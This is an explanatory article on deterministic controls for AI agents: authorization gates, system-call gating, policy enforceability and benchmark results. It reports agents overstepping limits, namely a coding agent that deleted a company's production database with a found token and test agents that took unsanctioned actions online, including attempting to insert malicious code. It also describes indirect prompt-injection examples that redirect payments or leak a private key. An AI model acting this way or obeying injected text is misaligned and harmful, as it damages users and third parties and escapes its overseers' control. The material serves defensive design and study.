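# Deterministic controls on AI agent actions: signed authorization, system-call gating and comparison of approved with executed behaviour

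## How agents act, and why the check sits outside the model

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by repeatedly proposing actions and reading their results. The model produces only text. The orchestration layer, which is ordinary software around the model, turns some of that text into file writes, payments, emails and network requests. These are the agent's effects, meaning changes or disclosures visible outside the agent. Deterministic controls are fixed rules, in code outside the model, that determine which proposed actions take effect. The same action under the same rules and recorded state always produces the same decision, whatever the model has read.

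The approach separates risk inference from enforcement. Risk inference is a fallible estimate, usually by a model, of whether an action is harmful or off-task. Enforcement is the step that allows, blocks or holds the action. A system can use a model's estimate as one input to its rules, but the rules still determine the outcome. Much of this approach comes from operating-system security of the 1970s and 1980s. It applies fairly well to agents because the people who built shared computers also had to run programs they did not trust.

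### The agent loop

Suppose an employee asks an agent to pay a 500-dollar invoice from a known supplier and email the receipt to one colleague. The orchestration layer first assembles a text for the model containing the operator's standing instructions, the employee's request, and a description of the available tools, which can read a file, send a payment, or send an email. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. Here the function reads a file, and the argument is the invoice's filename.

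The orchestration layer, not the model, opens the file. It parses the model's call, runs the function, adds the invoice's contents to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The text now includes an amount and an account number, so the model proposes a payment. The layer sends the payment and adds the bank's confirmation to the text. The model then proposes the email, which the layer also sends. The loop stops when the model produces an answer with no tool call.

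*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, treats the tool call as the natural unit of analysis because it is the point where a plan becomes an action in the outside world. Its definition of a tool call covers reads as well as writes. A read can disclose private information, and it also gives the agent text that someone else wrote.

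### Instructions and data in one stream

Now suppose the invoice contains an extra sentence under the line items: the supplier's bank details have changed, so pay into a different account and copy the receipt to an outside address. This is indirect prompt injection, an attack that puts instructions into content the agent reads while working. The attacker doesn't need a password or direct contact with the agent, only a way to get a document among those it reads.

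Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, explain why the model cannot reliably ignore such a sentence. The operator's instructions, the employee's request and the invoice all enter one context window, the single text the model processes. The network applies the same learned function to every token (a word or piece of a word) in that window. Labels that mark a passage as coming from the system or the user are also tokens, and an attacker can type them.

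Older systems solved the equivalent problem by keeping instructions separate from data. Before running code from a region of memory, a processor checks whether the operating system has marked that region as executable. A well-built database query sends the command and the user's values through separate channels. A language model has no separate channel for instructions, so whether it treats a passage as an instruction depends on the passage's content, which the attacker controls.

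Bhattarai and Vu turn this into a theorem. If a system distinguishes commands from data only by their content, there is some attacker-written text that the model will, with non-zero probability, treat as a trusted instruction. The result also covers a second model used as a guard, if it reads the same text. However, the proof is a sketch, and the probability could be very small. Bhattarai and Vu accept that training can reduce attack rates in practice.

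*Bounded Agents* (2026), a paper on permissions in multi-agent systems, cites a test by the security company Gray Swan in which all 13 frontier models complied with some injected instructions. Across 272,000 attacks, their compliance rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. Even one failure in 200 is a poor record for a payment system, because an attacker whose invoice fails today can send a slightly different one tomorrow.

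### The confused deputy

When a prompt injection makes the agent pay the wrong account, the agent uses its own valid permission to make payments, so nobody has to break into anything. Security researchers call this the "confused deputy" problem, a term that comes from a case involving a compiler.

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident at the timesharing company Tymshare. The company's compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operating system allowed it to write there. The billing records were in the same directory. The compiler also let users name a file for debugging output, and a user gave the name of the billing file. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write in the directory and let it overwrite the records.

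Every check passed. Hardy argued that the compiler acted with authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and could not specify which one it was using for a given write. He proposed using capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both name a resource and carry permission to use it. A user who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a capability for the output file. The user would have no capability for the billing file, and so could not make the compiler write to it.

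Surapani and colleagues describe prompt injection as a variant of the same problem, in which the agent acts on untrusted content with the human user's authority. They also distinguish authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorization, which settles whether this particular request is allowed. The bank that receives the agent's payment can authenticate it because the credential is genuine, but it cannot tell that the account number came from a stranger's text and not from the employee.

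The agent's problem is harder to fix than the compiler's. An engineer could rewrite the compiler to present the right authority with each write, but nobody can rely on a language model to do this, for the reasons Bhattarai and Vu give. The software around the model has to do it instead.

### The reference monitor

The standard design for such software dates from 1972, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and had to assume that some of them would write hostile programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. In an agent, the corresponding part is the gate, a deterministic component outside the model that decides on each proposed action by applying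 written rules, called the policy.

Anderson set three requirements:

- The monitor must be tamper-proof, because a program that can alter the monitor can switch off its own restrictions.
- The system must always invoke it. In agent terms, every effect passes the gate before it happens, a property called complete mediation (and one that real agent software often finds hard to achieve).
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases.

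Anderson concluded from the second requirement that any programs exempt from the check become part of the security mechanism, so they must also be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. All the components that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold are now called the trusted computing base.

Anderson's own example was a Honeywell computer whose hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but whose operating system mostly ran with that check suspended. The operating system itself could not count as the monitor, because a monitor must be small enough to verify, and Anderson thought the system's 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many. A gate that left its final decision to a language model would fail that requirement by a much wider margin.

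Bhattarai and Vu therefore leave the model out of the trusted computing base. In their design, the model proposes an action from a fixed vocabulary, a policy checker that contains no language model returns "allow" or "deny", and a trusted adapter turns the proposal into a real call only if it is allowed. In the invoice case, the injected sentence can still change what the model proposes, but it can't change the checker's answer unless the checker takes its facts from the same invoice.

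A gate that fails closed denies any action it cannot finish checking. If the list of known suppliers is unreachable, for example, the invoice goes unpaid until somebody fixes the problem. The delay is annoying, but an attacker gains nothing by breaking the list.

Bhattarai and Vu claim only what they call authorization security, meaning that forbidden actions do not run. This is narrower than overall safety, because if the policy lets an agent send email, the gate will let a harmful email through.

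### Two incidents in 2026

Agents can exceed their authority without any attacker. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports that the deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted more than 30 hours. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said the agent deleted the database on its own initiative while doing a routine task.

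The hosting company, Railway, published its own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, in which Abdelwahab confirms that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. The agent had come across a valid access token on the user's machine and used it, and Railway's API carried out the request as it would have for a deployment script. The token gave access to the whole account, which was far more than the work required. The API also carried out deletions immediately, whereas Railway's web dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo them. Railway recovered the data and has since added the same delay to the API.

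Most headlines focused on the agent's "confession", a text it generated afterwards listing the safety rules it had broken. Such a text is weak evidence of why the model acted, since a model will produce a plausible explanation on request. It does suggest that the rule against destructive commands was in the model's instructions and that nothing outside the model enforced it.

The other case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. In July 2026 AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models. Its *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations on the live internet, in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, and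 a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no real-world harm from the actions.

AISI had deliberately switched off the developers' misuse filters, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within its intended scope, so 10 in 122 is not a rate for ordinary use. No agent escaped its sandbox, the isolated machine it ran on. AISI had opened internet access so that agents could download tools, and some agents used it for other purposes.

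*AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) calls this an authority failure, as opposed to a containment failure, in which an agent defeats the controls around it. The PocketOS deletion also fits the description of an authority failure. In both cases, the agent's capability was much wider than the authority anyone had meant to give it.

A gate closes that gap only if someone has written down the narrower permission. Railway's interface did check the deletion request and correctly applied its rule, which required only a valid token. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not thought models with alignment training needed that instruction. It is now building finer network controls and monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions as they happen.

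### Measuring attacks and lost work

Much of the research on controls against injection attacks tests them on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a simulated environment in which agents use tools and some of the data they read contains attacks. It has four settings: an office workspace, a Slack chat server, a travel agency and a bank. It includes 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, and pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gives 629 attack cases. One banking task is to pay a bill from a text file, and one attacker goal in that setting is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account, so the invoice example is close to a real test case.

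The benchmark has since grown. *SecOPD* (2026), a paper on training models to resist injection, reports that version 1.2.1 has 949 pairs. All the added pairs are in the office workspace, so averages from different versions are not quite comparable.

Ordinary code grades each run by inspecting the simulated environment before and after, checking, for instance, whether the money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge. Two of their measures are used throughout the field. The attack success rate is the share of attack cases in which the agent completes the attacker's goal. Benign utility is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes when no attack is present.

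Attack success rate and benign utility need to be read together, since an agent that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. In the tests in *Kairos* (2026), a paper on an enforcement system for agents, the model GPT-4.1 with no defence had an attack success rate of 47.0% and a benign utility of 82.7%. A detector for injected text reduced attack success to 9.5% but also reduced benign utility to 40.1%. The loss of utility is not always so large. In *CT0* (2026), a paper on a cybersecurity model, one guard cut successful attacks from 16 to 4 out of 64 but also cut completed ordinary tasks from 23 to 13 out of 32. With another guard, 2 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 22 tasks.

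Deterministic rules can also stop agents from completing legitimate tasks. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a permission gateway for agents, includes a small trial on 20 banking pairs. A strict list of approved payees cut benign utility from 100% to 80% because it blocked one legitimate first payment to a new payee. Both models had an attack success rate of zero without any defence, so the gateway could not improve that measure. It still blocked seven calls that the models made in the attacker's favour.

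An attack success rate of zero can hide some bad behaviour. *Bounded Agents* points out that AgentDojo grades the final state of the environment, so an injected call can run without counting as a successful attack if some precondition was missing. Testing with fixed attack texts can also make defences look stronger than they are. *AutoDojo* (2026) found that attacks which adapt to the defence succeed more often against many defences, especially when the user's request leaves a lot for the agent to fill in.

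### Three techniques

These controls differ mainly in where they check the agent. Cryptographic authorization lets an action run only if it carries a valid signature from someone entitled to approve exactly that action, so a 500-dollar payment to a different account would fail. System-call gating makes the operating system check every system call from any program the agent has started. A system call is a program's request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, for instance to open a file or a network connection. A semantic execution diff compares the meaning, not the text, of the actions the employee approved and the effects the system observed, and would flag a second recipient on the email with the receipt.

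## Using a model's risk estimate without letting it decide

All three techniques need a gate that allows or denies a given action, and a model's risk estimate can be one of the gate's inputs.

### Propose, decide, execute

Bhattarai and Vu's design has three phases: propose, decide and execute. The decide phase uses a "finite action calculus", made up of a finite set of action types, a type system for their arguments, a set of policy conditions and an authorization function, σ. The function takes an action type, its arguments and a context, and returns allow or deny. The context holds facts such as the user's identity and the source of the latest input.

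In one example, a research assistant can search, read a document, summarise it, write to memory, send an email, or declassify information. One rule forbids emails containing confidential material that nobody has declassified. Suppose a PDF contains hidden text telling the agent to email out the user's private key. The model may well propose that email, but the key carries a confidential label, so σ returns deny even if nobody recognises the hidden text as an attack.

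Bhattarai and Vu state the guarantee as a theorem about what they call a command gate. The theorem assumes that engineers implement σ correctly, meaning that σ is deterministic, contains no language model, and every action passes through it. Under those assumptions, no sequence of model outputs can cause an action to run if the action is outside the finite set or σ returns deny for it.

The conclusion follows almost by definition from those assumptions. The theorem is still useful because it replaces a question about how a model will react to unknown text with questions about ordinary code, which engineers can inspect and test. But it takes the policy and the context as given. If somebody has labelled the private key as public, σ allows the email and the theorem still holds. Bhattarai and Vu report no measurements, only targets, including zero forbidden calls, less than 5% false-positive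 blocks and a median delay under 50 milliseconds.

### The authorization function

Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, specifies a version that also handles identity and record-keeping, called the Open Agent Passport. Its core is one function:

authorize(T, P, Π) → (D, L)

T is the tool call, with its arguments and context. P is the agent's "passport", a signed credential that lists its identity, the kinds of action it may take and its limits. Π is a set of rules for one kind of action, such as refunds. The function returns a decision D (allow, deny or escalate for human approval) and a signed log entry L.

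Uchibeke requires five properties:

- **Determinism:** the same call, passport and policy always produce the same decision, with no model involved in the evaluation.
- **Completeness:** every valid combination of inputs produces a decision.
- **Fail-closed behaviour:** an invalid, expired or suspended passport, or a missing policy, leads to denial.
- **Non-bypassability:** the call cannot run unless the decision is allow.
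- **Auditability:** every decision produces a signed log entry.

For the 500-dollar invoice payment, the function first checks that the agent's passport is active and lists payments among its capabilities. It then looks for a payment policy and checks that the registry has verified the agent's owner as thoroughly as that policy requires. Next it evaluates the policy's rules, typically three to eight, and denies the payment if any rule's denial condition holds. Otherwise, it returns escalate if the passport requires human approval and allow if it doesn't. The rules can only compare numbers and look up values in lists, so the evaluation always finishes.

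A policy that limits each transaction to 5,000 dollars allows the payment. It also allows a 500-dollar payment to the attacker's account, unless the policy lists permitted recipients.

The algorithm cannot secure non-bypassability by itself, because that depends on the orchestration layer calling the function before every tool call, which Uchibeke lists as an assumption. The reference software doesn't implement escalation yet. Because the function judges each call separately, an attacker could split a large transfer into several small ones that each stay under the limit. Excluding the network trip, the median decision took 53 milliseconds, close to Bhattarai and Vu's target.

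### What "deterministic" promises

A gate that always gives the same decision on the same inputs can still be wrong. If someone has added the attacker's account to the list of approved suppliers, the gate will approve every payment to it and sign a valid log entry for each.

Because reproducible decisions don't vary between runs, engineers can test a rule once and rely on the result until somebody changes the rule. They can also replay a bad decision to find its cause. An attacker gains nothing by resending a request that failed, but can exploit any gap in the rules repeatedly until somebody closes it.

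A fixed rule can still give different decisions on the same action if one of its inputs is a model's estimate, because that estimate may change between runs.

### A permissive policy against a strict one

APort, the company Uchibeke founded to develop the passport system, ran a public contest in which people tried to talk a banking agent into transferring money. On the easiest level, 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) succeeded. On the hardest level, none of the 879 attempts succeeded, and nobody claimed the $5,000 prize.

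The strictness of the two policies explains nearly all of that difference. The easiest level's policy permitted payments to anyone, up to a high limit, so the gate was supposed to let them through. In 202 attempts the model never proposed a transfer, and the gate allowed 581 of the 586 calls it received. Seven of the wins came from a trial period before the gate was fully in place. The hardest level's policy granted no capabilities and set a limit of zero dollars, so no transfer could have gone through, even one requested by the account's owner.

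The paper is slightly inconsistent about the strict policy. Its discussion of limitations describes the policy as allowing some recipients, but its results section and a later companion paper both describe an empty list of capabilities. Participants also chose which level to attack, so the two groups may have differed. The zero does show that the gate worked as built, because it made 1,911 decisions at that level and denied every call.

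The companion paper, *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026), makes a fairer comparison. Uchibeke replayed 4,371 attacks from the contest against 14 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, with and without the gate. The informative results come from the three middle levels, where the policy named one to three permitted payment recipients. Money went to someone else in 140 of 76,842 runs with the model alone and in none of 69,297 runs with the gate. Many runs reuse attacks from the same contest session, so Uchibeke bases the error margin on the 790 sessions. The data are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.38% per session with the gate.

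Without the gate, the models paid a forbidden recipient in only about 0.2% of runs, and two of the 790 sessions produced half of those failures. With the gate, they paid no forbidden recipients, and 25,370 other payments still went through. Each of those payments followed a message from someone trying to cheat the bank, though, and Uchibeke doesn't judge whether any were legitimate. The experiment counted payments to forbidden recipients, which the gate was built to block, so a correctly configured gate was bound to score zero. The result is good evidence that the software applies its rules, but it is little help in choosing them.

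### The objection that intent is a matter of meaning

A list of permitted recipients only works if somebody can write it in advance. *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) describes a user, Alice, who asks her agent to refund $1,500 to Bob. An attacker, Eve, has planted a note in Alice's transaction history telling the agent to send $1,500 to Eve. Both payments use the same tool and amount. Only Alice's request makes one of them right, and a fixed rule can't interpret it. A critic could fairly conclude that some model still has to judge meaning, and that deterministic control only moves the fallible step elsewhere.

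Bhattarai and Vu address a related objection, that designing a gate is intractable because nobody can decide in general whether an action is safe. They reply that the gate only enforces policies that humans have specified. That seems right, but it doesn't help Alice, who has written a request but no policy.

*LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 328 risky situations in a simulated tool environment. When asked about a short, abstract description of each situation, the models recognised the risk more than 98% of the time. When they read the full record of an agent's actions, this fell to between 60.3% and 88.4%. When the models were themselves the agents in these situations, they acted safely in only 4.8% to 25.6% of cases.

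The models date from 2023 to early 2025. The situations came from runs in which an agent had already done something risky, so low scores on the acting test partly reflect how the situations were selected. Still, a model that acts badly may be a decent critic of the same action. When Tang and colleagues had a second copy of GPT-4o review each proposed action, with the situation rewritten in abstract terms, the share of safe outcomes rose from 9.1% to 72.3%. More than a quarter of the cases were still unsafe, which is a good reason not to let the critic make the final decision.

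### Attributes from a model, verdict from a rule

For each proposed tool call, MetaPermit requires a model to fill in five attributes, choosing each value from a short list.

| Attribute | Question | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Does the user want something done, or only a conversation? | true, false |
| Clarity | Can one tell what the user wants? | clear, ambiguous, incomprehensible |
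| Risk | Could the action do irreversible harm or disclose private data? | high, low |
| Tool alignment | Does this tool serve the user's goal? | direct, prerequisite, supporting, misaligned |
| Input alignment | Does the user's request justify these arguments? | aligned, misaligned |

A fixed policy then applies the first matching rule in an ordered list. It denies the call if the user asked for no action, if the goal is incomprehensible, or if either the tool or the arguments are misaligned. It also denies high-risk calls when the goal is ambiguous or the tool is only supporting. It allows the remaining low-risk calls, and high-risk calls when the goal is clear and the tool is necessary. It denies anything else, including any call for which the model gives a malformed answer.

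The attributes have 96 possible combinations, and only eight of them lead to "allow", so a person can check the whole policy by hand. For the payment to Eve, a correct form has the values "true", "clear", "high", "direct" and "misaligned", and the policy denies the payment because of the last value. For the payment to Bob, the last value is "aligned", and the policy allows it.

Ma and colleagues tested the system on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, an extension with more open-ended tasks. With the model Qwen3-235B, attack success fell from 26.5% to zero, but the share of users' own tasks that the agent completed while under attack also fell, from 62.4% to 50.1%. Most of that loss came from the open-ended tasks, such as those in the GitHub setting, where completion fell from 69.1% to 19.2%.

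They also compared the system with a version in which the same model answered "permit" or "deny" directly. With Qwen3-235B, the attributes and fixed policy let through no attacks and completed 29.25% of user tasks, while direct answers let through 0.25% of attacks and completed 12.75% of tasks. With MiniMax-M2.7, the attributes and fixed policy let through 0.20% of attacks and completed 45.66% of tasks, compared with 0.61% and 41.96% for direct answers. All the attack rates are below 1%, so the difference in completed tasks is more informative.

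Ma and colleagues credit the attributes for this gain because, they say, the two versions differ only in output format. But the prompts in their appendix differ in much more than format. The attribute prompt warns that tool results may contain injections and lists the kinds of instruction to ignore, while the direct prompt is a few lines long and has no such warning. The comparison shows that the attribute prompt as a whole works better than a bare request for a verdict, but the warnings may account for some of the gain.

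### Limits drawn from the user's request

MetaPermit runs its model at every tool call, when the agent may already have read an attacker's text. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) uses a model only at the start of the task, to produce a policy from the user's request and the tool descriptions, both of which the system trusts. A deterministic monitor then applies that policy to every call.

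Some limits come from the user's request. If the user writes "email the report to Alice, using at most two messages", the model extracts Alice as a permitted recipient and a maximum of two emails. The other limits come from past attack-free runs of similar tasks. They include a list of the tools used in those runs and thresholds for the number of tool calls, calls that change data or contact a third party, and tokens. By default, each threshold is the 95th percentile of the corresponding count in those runs.

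The monitor keeps running totals, so it can catch harm that builds up over many permitted steps. In an example from Du and colleagues, an injected log entry makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. Each restart is permitted, but together they keep the service offline. Splitting a large transfer into smaller permitted ones works the same way, and a stated limit on total spending would stop it.

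The monitor blocks any call that violates an explicit limit or uses a tool that isn't on the list. When a call would exceed a behavioural threshold, the monitor holds it and prompts the agent to reread the request and reconsider. It then multiplies that threshold by 1.5. The agent can propose the call again if it still judges the call necessary.

This difference makes sense because the limits come from different sources. A third email to Alice contradicts what the user asked for, whereas an unusually long run may just be a difficult task. Each threshold is set so that about one in twenty harmless past runs exceeded it, and blocking all such runs would break legitimate work. The multiplier keeps the monitor from interrupting at every further step. With a threshold of 10 tool calls, an agent that always insists would face a check at its 11th, 16th, 23rd, 34th and 51st calls and could continue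 after each one.

The explicit limits and the tool list are enforcement in the strict sense, but the thresholds leave the decision to the agent's own model, which injected text may still be influencing. The thresholds still seem to help in some cases. On AgentDyn, the explicit limits cut attack success from 53.7% to 9.1%, the tool list cut it to 5.9%, and the thresholds cut it to 1.4%, though they also reduced completed tasks under attack from 63.6% to 57.3%. On telecom tasks from DTap, a benchmark covering 14 domains, the thresholds left attack success unchanged at 6.4%.

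Across all of DTap, attack success fell from 38.7% to 16.5%, with almost no loss of benign utility. When Du and colleagues optimised attacks against the system on the telecom tasks, success rose from 6.4% to as much as 15.7%. All of these successes came through altered tool descriptions, which the system was designed to treat as tamper-proof. In one case, the altered description included an instruction to round a bill up, so the agent looked up the right customer, found a balance of 75.89 dollars and reported 80. The tool call itself was harmless, and a monitor that checks only tool calls cannot catch a false answer.

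RATION also fails open in one case. If the model twice returns an invalid set of explicit limits, the task runs with only the limits from past runs. MetaPermit denies the call after the same kind of failure.

### Following a wrong attribute to a wrong decision

The invoice case shows what happens when the model's estimate is wrong. The employee asks the agent to pay an invoice but doesn't give an account number, so the agent has to take one from the invoice, where the injected sentence supplies the attacker's number. MetaPermit instructs the model to mark arguments the user left open as aligned if they seem reasonable given the request, and a bank account printed on the supplier's invoice may well seem reasonable.

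The form would then contain the values true, clear, high, direct and aligned. No denial rule matches them, but the rule for clear and necessary calls does, so the gate allows the payment. It will make the same mistake whenever it receives those five values.

The critic is therefore right that the system still relies on a model's judgement, which can be wrong. But the fixed rules limit the effect of an error, because the model can't invent a new permission or change the policy. The company can also use the log to find which attribute was wrong and which rule relied on it, then respond with a stricter rule. For example, it could require a registered payee for every high-risk payment, regardless of how the model assesses the arguments. Ma and colleagues accurately describe their guarantee as "architectural rather than semantic".

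The results also depend heavily on the model. With the much smaller Qwen3-8B and the same rules, 1.5% of attacks succeeded overall and 5.8% in the banking tasks. In another test, MiniMax-M2.7 received 95 malicious calls, together with injected text that revealed the rules and asked for favourable values. The policy allowed none of the calls, but the injection changed the risk rating from high to low in 16.8% of them. The two alignment attributes accounted for nearly all the blocking, so a mistake in them is more dangerous than a mistake in the risk rating.

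The estimates also vary by chance, so the system as a whole is not deterministic even though its policy is. Ma and colleagues ran 50 authorization queries 20 times each, with identical inputs. All five attributes stayed the same across the 20 runs for only 6% of the queries. Different attribute values often lead to the same verdict, so the final verdict was more stable. It stayed the same for 42% of the queries, compared with 32% when the model answered directly. The abstract reports this as 31% more consistent, which is correct as a ratio, but the verdict still changed at least once for more than half of the queries.

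Reducing an estimate to a few fixed values can also discard information that the rule needs. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent about to send text based on two earlier messages to an outside service. A classifier puts the chance that each message reveals a secret at 0.45 and 0.25. With a threshold of 0.50, both messages count as harmless, so the rule always allows the text to be sent. But the chance that at least one message reveals a secret is 1 − 0.55 × 0.75, or about 0.59, if the two are independent, and it could be as high as 0.70 if they are not. A lower threshold would catch this case but would also block more harmless messages, as it would with any fallible judge.

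Their alternative keeps the probabilities, carries them through the rules, and compares the worst case for the whole chain of actions with a single threshold. Suppose one file has a 0.9 chance of being sensitive and is processed by a redaction tool that has a 0.1 chance of failing. The agent then merges the result with a second file that has a 0.2 chance of being sensitive. If these three events are independent, the risk for the merged file is 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2, or 27.2%. Without that assumption, it can reach 0.1 + 0.2, or 30.0%. A gate that blocks at 30% would stop the file only if it used the second calculation.

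The cautious figure is better because errors in such tools tend to be correlated. A redaction tool that misses a name on its first pass will probably miss it on the second. The decision is still deterministic given the scores, but Solko-Breslin and colleagues have to assume that attackers can't change how often the classifiers fail. This is doubtful for any classifier that reads text an attacker wrote, as the altered risk ratings in the MetaPermit test suggest.

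## Which rules a deterministic gate can enforce

A gate can check the actions an agent has already taken and the one it proposes next. It can enforce a policy exactly only if that information is enough to detect a violation before it happens. Many useful rules meet this condition, but some that sound sensible do not, however well the gate is built.

### Violations that show in a finite history

Suppose a company's agent may pay any one supplier at most 5,000 dollars a day. If the agent breaks this rule, one payment takes the total past the limit, and nothing the agent does later can undo the violation. Computer scientists call such a rule a safety property, meaning that every history that violates it begins with a finite sequence of events, called a bad prefix, after which nothing can satisfy the rule. "Every payment eventually gets a confirmation" is not a safety property. No finite history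 can prove a violation, because an unconfirmed payment may still be confirmed later.

Schneider proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a monitor that stops a program when its next step would break the policy can enforce only safety properties. The monitor watches a single run, so whether that run complies can't depend on other runs. It has no information about later steps, and the program might halt at any point, so the monitor has to stop an unacceptable partial run even if some continuation would have made it acceptable. It also has to reject a bad run after finitely many steps. Any policy that meets these conditions is a safety property.

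One of Schneider's examples forbids sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read", and rejects any send once it reaches "file read". This rule would stop the invoice agent from emailing a receipt, because the agent has to read the invoice first.

The rule is crude because no such monitor can exactly enforce the intended requirement, that messages not reveal the file's contents. Whether a message reveals a secret depends partly on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different, which a monitor can't determine by observing a single run. The monitor can only enforce a stricter rule, which also blocks some harmless messages.

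Adding a deadline can turn other rules into safety properties. Changing "nobody waits forever" to "nobody waits more than a minute" gives the rule a bad prefix, which is any run where someone has already waited longer than a minute. "Every payment gets a confirmation within 24 hours" is a safety property for the same reason, but a gate can't stop time from passing, so it could only report a missed deadline, not prevent it.

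### Holding actions back

Schneider's monitors can only let a step through or halt the program. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker analysed a stronger kind, the edit automaton, which can also suppress or insert actions. They required a monitor to be sound, meaning that the actions visible outside always obey the policy, and transparent, meaning that it leaves a run that already obeys the policy effectively unchanged.

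An edit automaton can enforce additional rules because it can report an action to the program as done while holding it back. For example, it can report that a payment has gone through but withhold the payment until the confirmation arrives. If no confirmation arrives, the payment never happens. Database transactions work in much the same way.

Ligatti and colleagues proved that this technique can enforce any computable "renewal property" that permits doing nothing. Under a renewal property, an infinite run is valid exactly when infinitely many of its initial segments are valid. Renewal properties include all safety properties and some others.

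Even so, some reasonable rules don't qualify. Suppose each payment needs its own confirmation, and an agent always starts a new payment before the previous one is confirmed. Every payment is eventually confirmed, so the run obeys the rule. But at least one payment is always unconfirmed, so the monitor would hold all the payments back forever. Ligatti and colleagues give an example with the same structure, in which a program always opens a new resource before closing the previous one.

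A more serious problem for agents is that a monitor can't fake every action. If it fakes sending an email, no reply will come, so it can't observe how the program would handle one.

### The exact boundary for an agent's gate

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, adapts this theory to gates that must decide before an irreversible tool call runs. The running example is an assistant that sends emails and payments under three policies:

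- **P1:** never email personal data to a recipient who isn't on the approved list.
- **P2:** never let the day's transfers to any one recipient exceed a cap.
- **P3:** send nothing after the user revokes access.

Software can check P2 and P3 by looking up facts. P1 depends on whether a text contains personal data. In practice a model has to judge that, so P1 needs a separate analysis.

For policies that depend only on reliable facts, Ray's Theorem 1 gives the exact limit. A deterministic gate can enforce a nonempty policy P if and only if

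P is a safety property and Good(P) ∈ RA[T; Π].

Good(P) is the set of finite histories that have not yet broken P. Π is a fixed list of yes-or-no facts that the gate can look up without error, and T is the set of tests it may apply, such as comparing a total with a cap. A register automaton is a machine with finitely many states and storage for a few values. Ray's version also has a separate counter for each key, such as a payee. RA[T; Π] contains every set of histories that a register automaton can recognise using those tests and facts. "Enforce" here means that the gate is sound and transparent.

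One half of the proof constructs a gate that runs the automaton alongside the agent and blocks any action that would lead to a bad state.

The other half of the proof is by contradiction. If P isn't a safety property, some infinite history violates P even though every finite prefix of it could still continue into a compliant history. A transparent gate must allow each step, because at that point it can't distinguish the history from a compliant one. It therefore allows the whole violating history, so it isn't sound.

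To enforce P2, for example, the gate keeps a total, s, for each pair of recipient and day. When the agent proposes a transfer of v dollars, the gate blocks it if s + v exceeds the cap and otherwise adds v to s. With a cap of 5,000 dollars and 4,800 already paid, it blocks a transfer of 500. Keeping a total also lets the gate stop the split transfers that Uchibeke's call-by-call function would miss. P3 needs only a flag that revocation switches on.

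A gate can't enforce the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". If it blocks the first payment, it isn't transparent, because the confirmation might have been about to arrive. If it allows the payment, it isn't sound, because the confirmation may never come and nobody can recall the money. Ray shows that substituting another action or deciding at random doesn't help.

Systems that defer effects, such as the one in *Kairos*, can enforce some of the extra rules that an edit automaton can. Changing the rule is often simpler. For example, "No payment without an earlier confirmation" is a safety property, and any gate that records confirmations can enforce it.

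### Checking a policy before using it

A gate can enforce a policy that nobody can fully analyse. A typing mistake can leave a rule that never applies, so someone writing a policy might want to check whether it can ever block anything. Ray proves that no program can do this check for every policy if the rule language includes two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero. Two such counters are enough to simulate any computer program, so a program that could check every policy could also determine whether any given program halts, which no algorithm can do.

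The question can be answered for a more limited language, in which counters can only go up and rules compare each counter with a fixed number, never with another counter. The language also limits how the parts of a policy can interact. P2 and P3 both fit within these limits.

The checker can treat all totals above a cap as the same value, because the exact amount no longer matters once the cap is passed. It also only has to examine one representative recipient, because each recipient's total is independent of the others. With these two simplifications, the problem is in PSPACE, so the memory needed grows only polynomially with the size of the policy, though the running time may grow much faster.

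The daily cap uses a new counter each day, so no counter has to reset at midnight. The date has to come from a clock that the agent can't change. If a company let refunds reduce the running total, its policy would fall outside this limited language. The gate could still enforce the cap, but Ray's guarantee that a tool can analyse the policy would no longer apply.

### When the fact comes from a fallible judge

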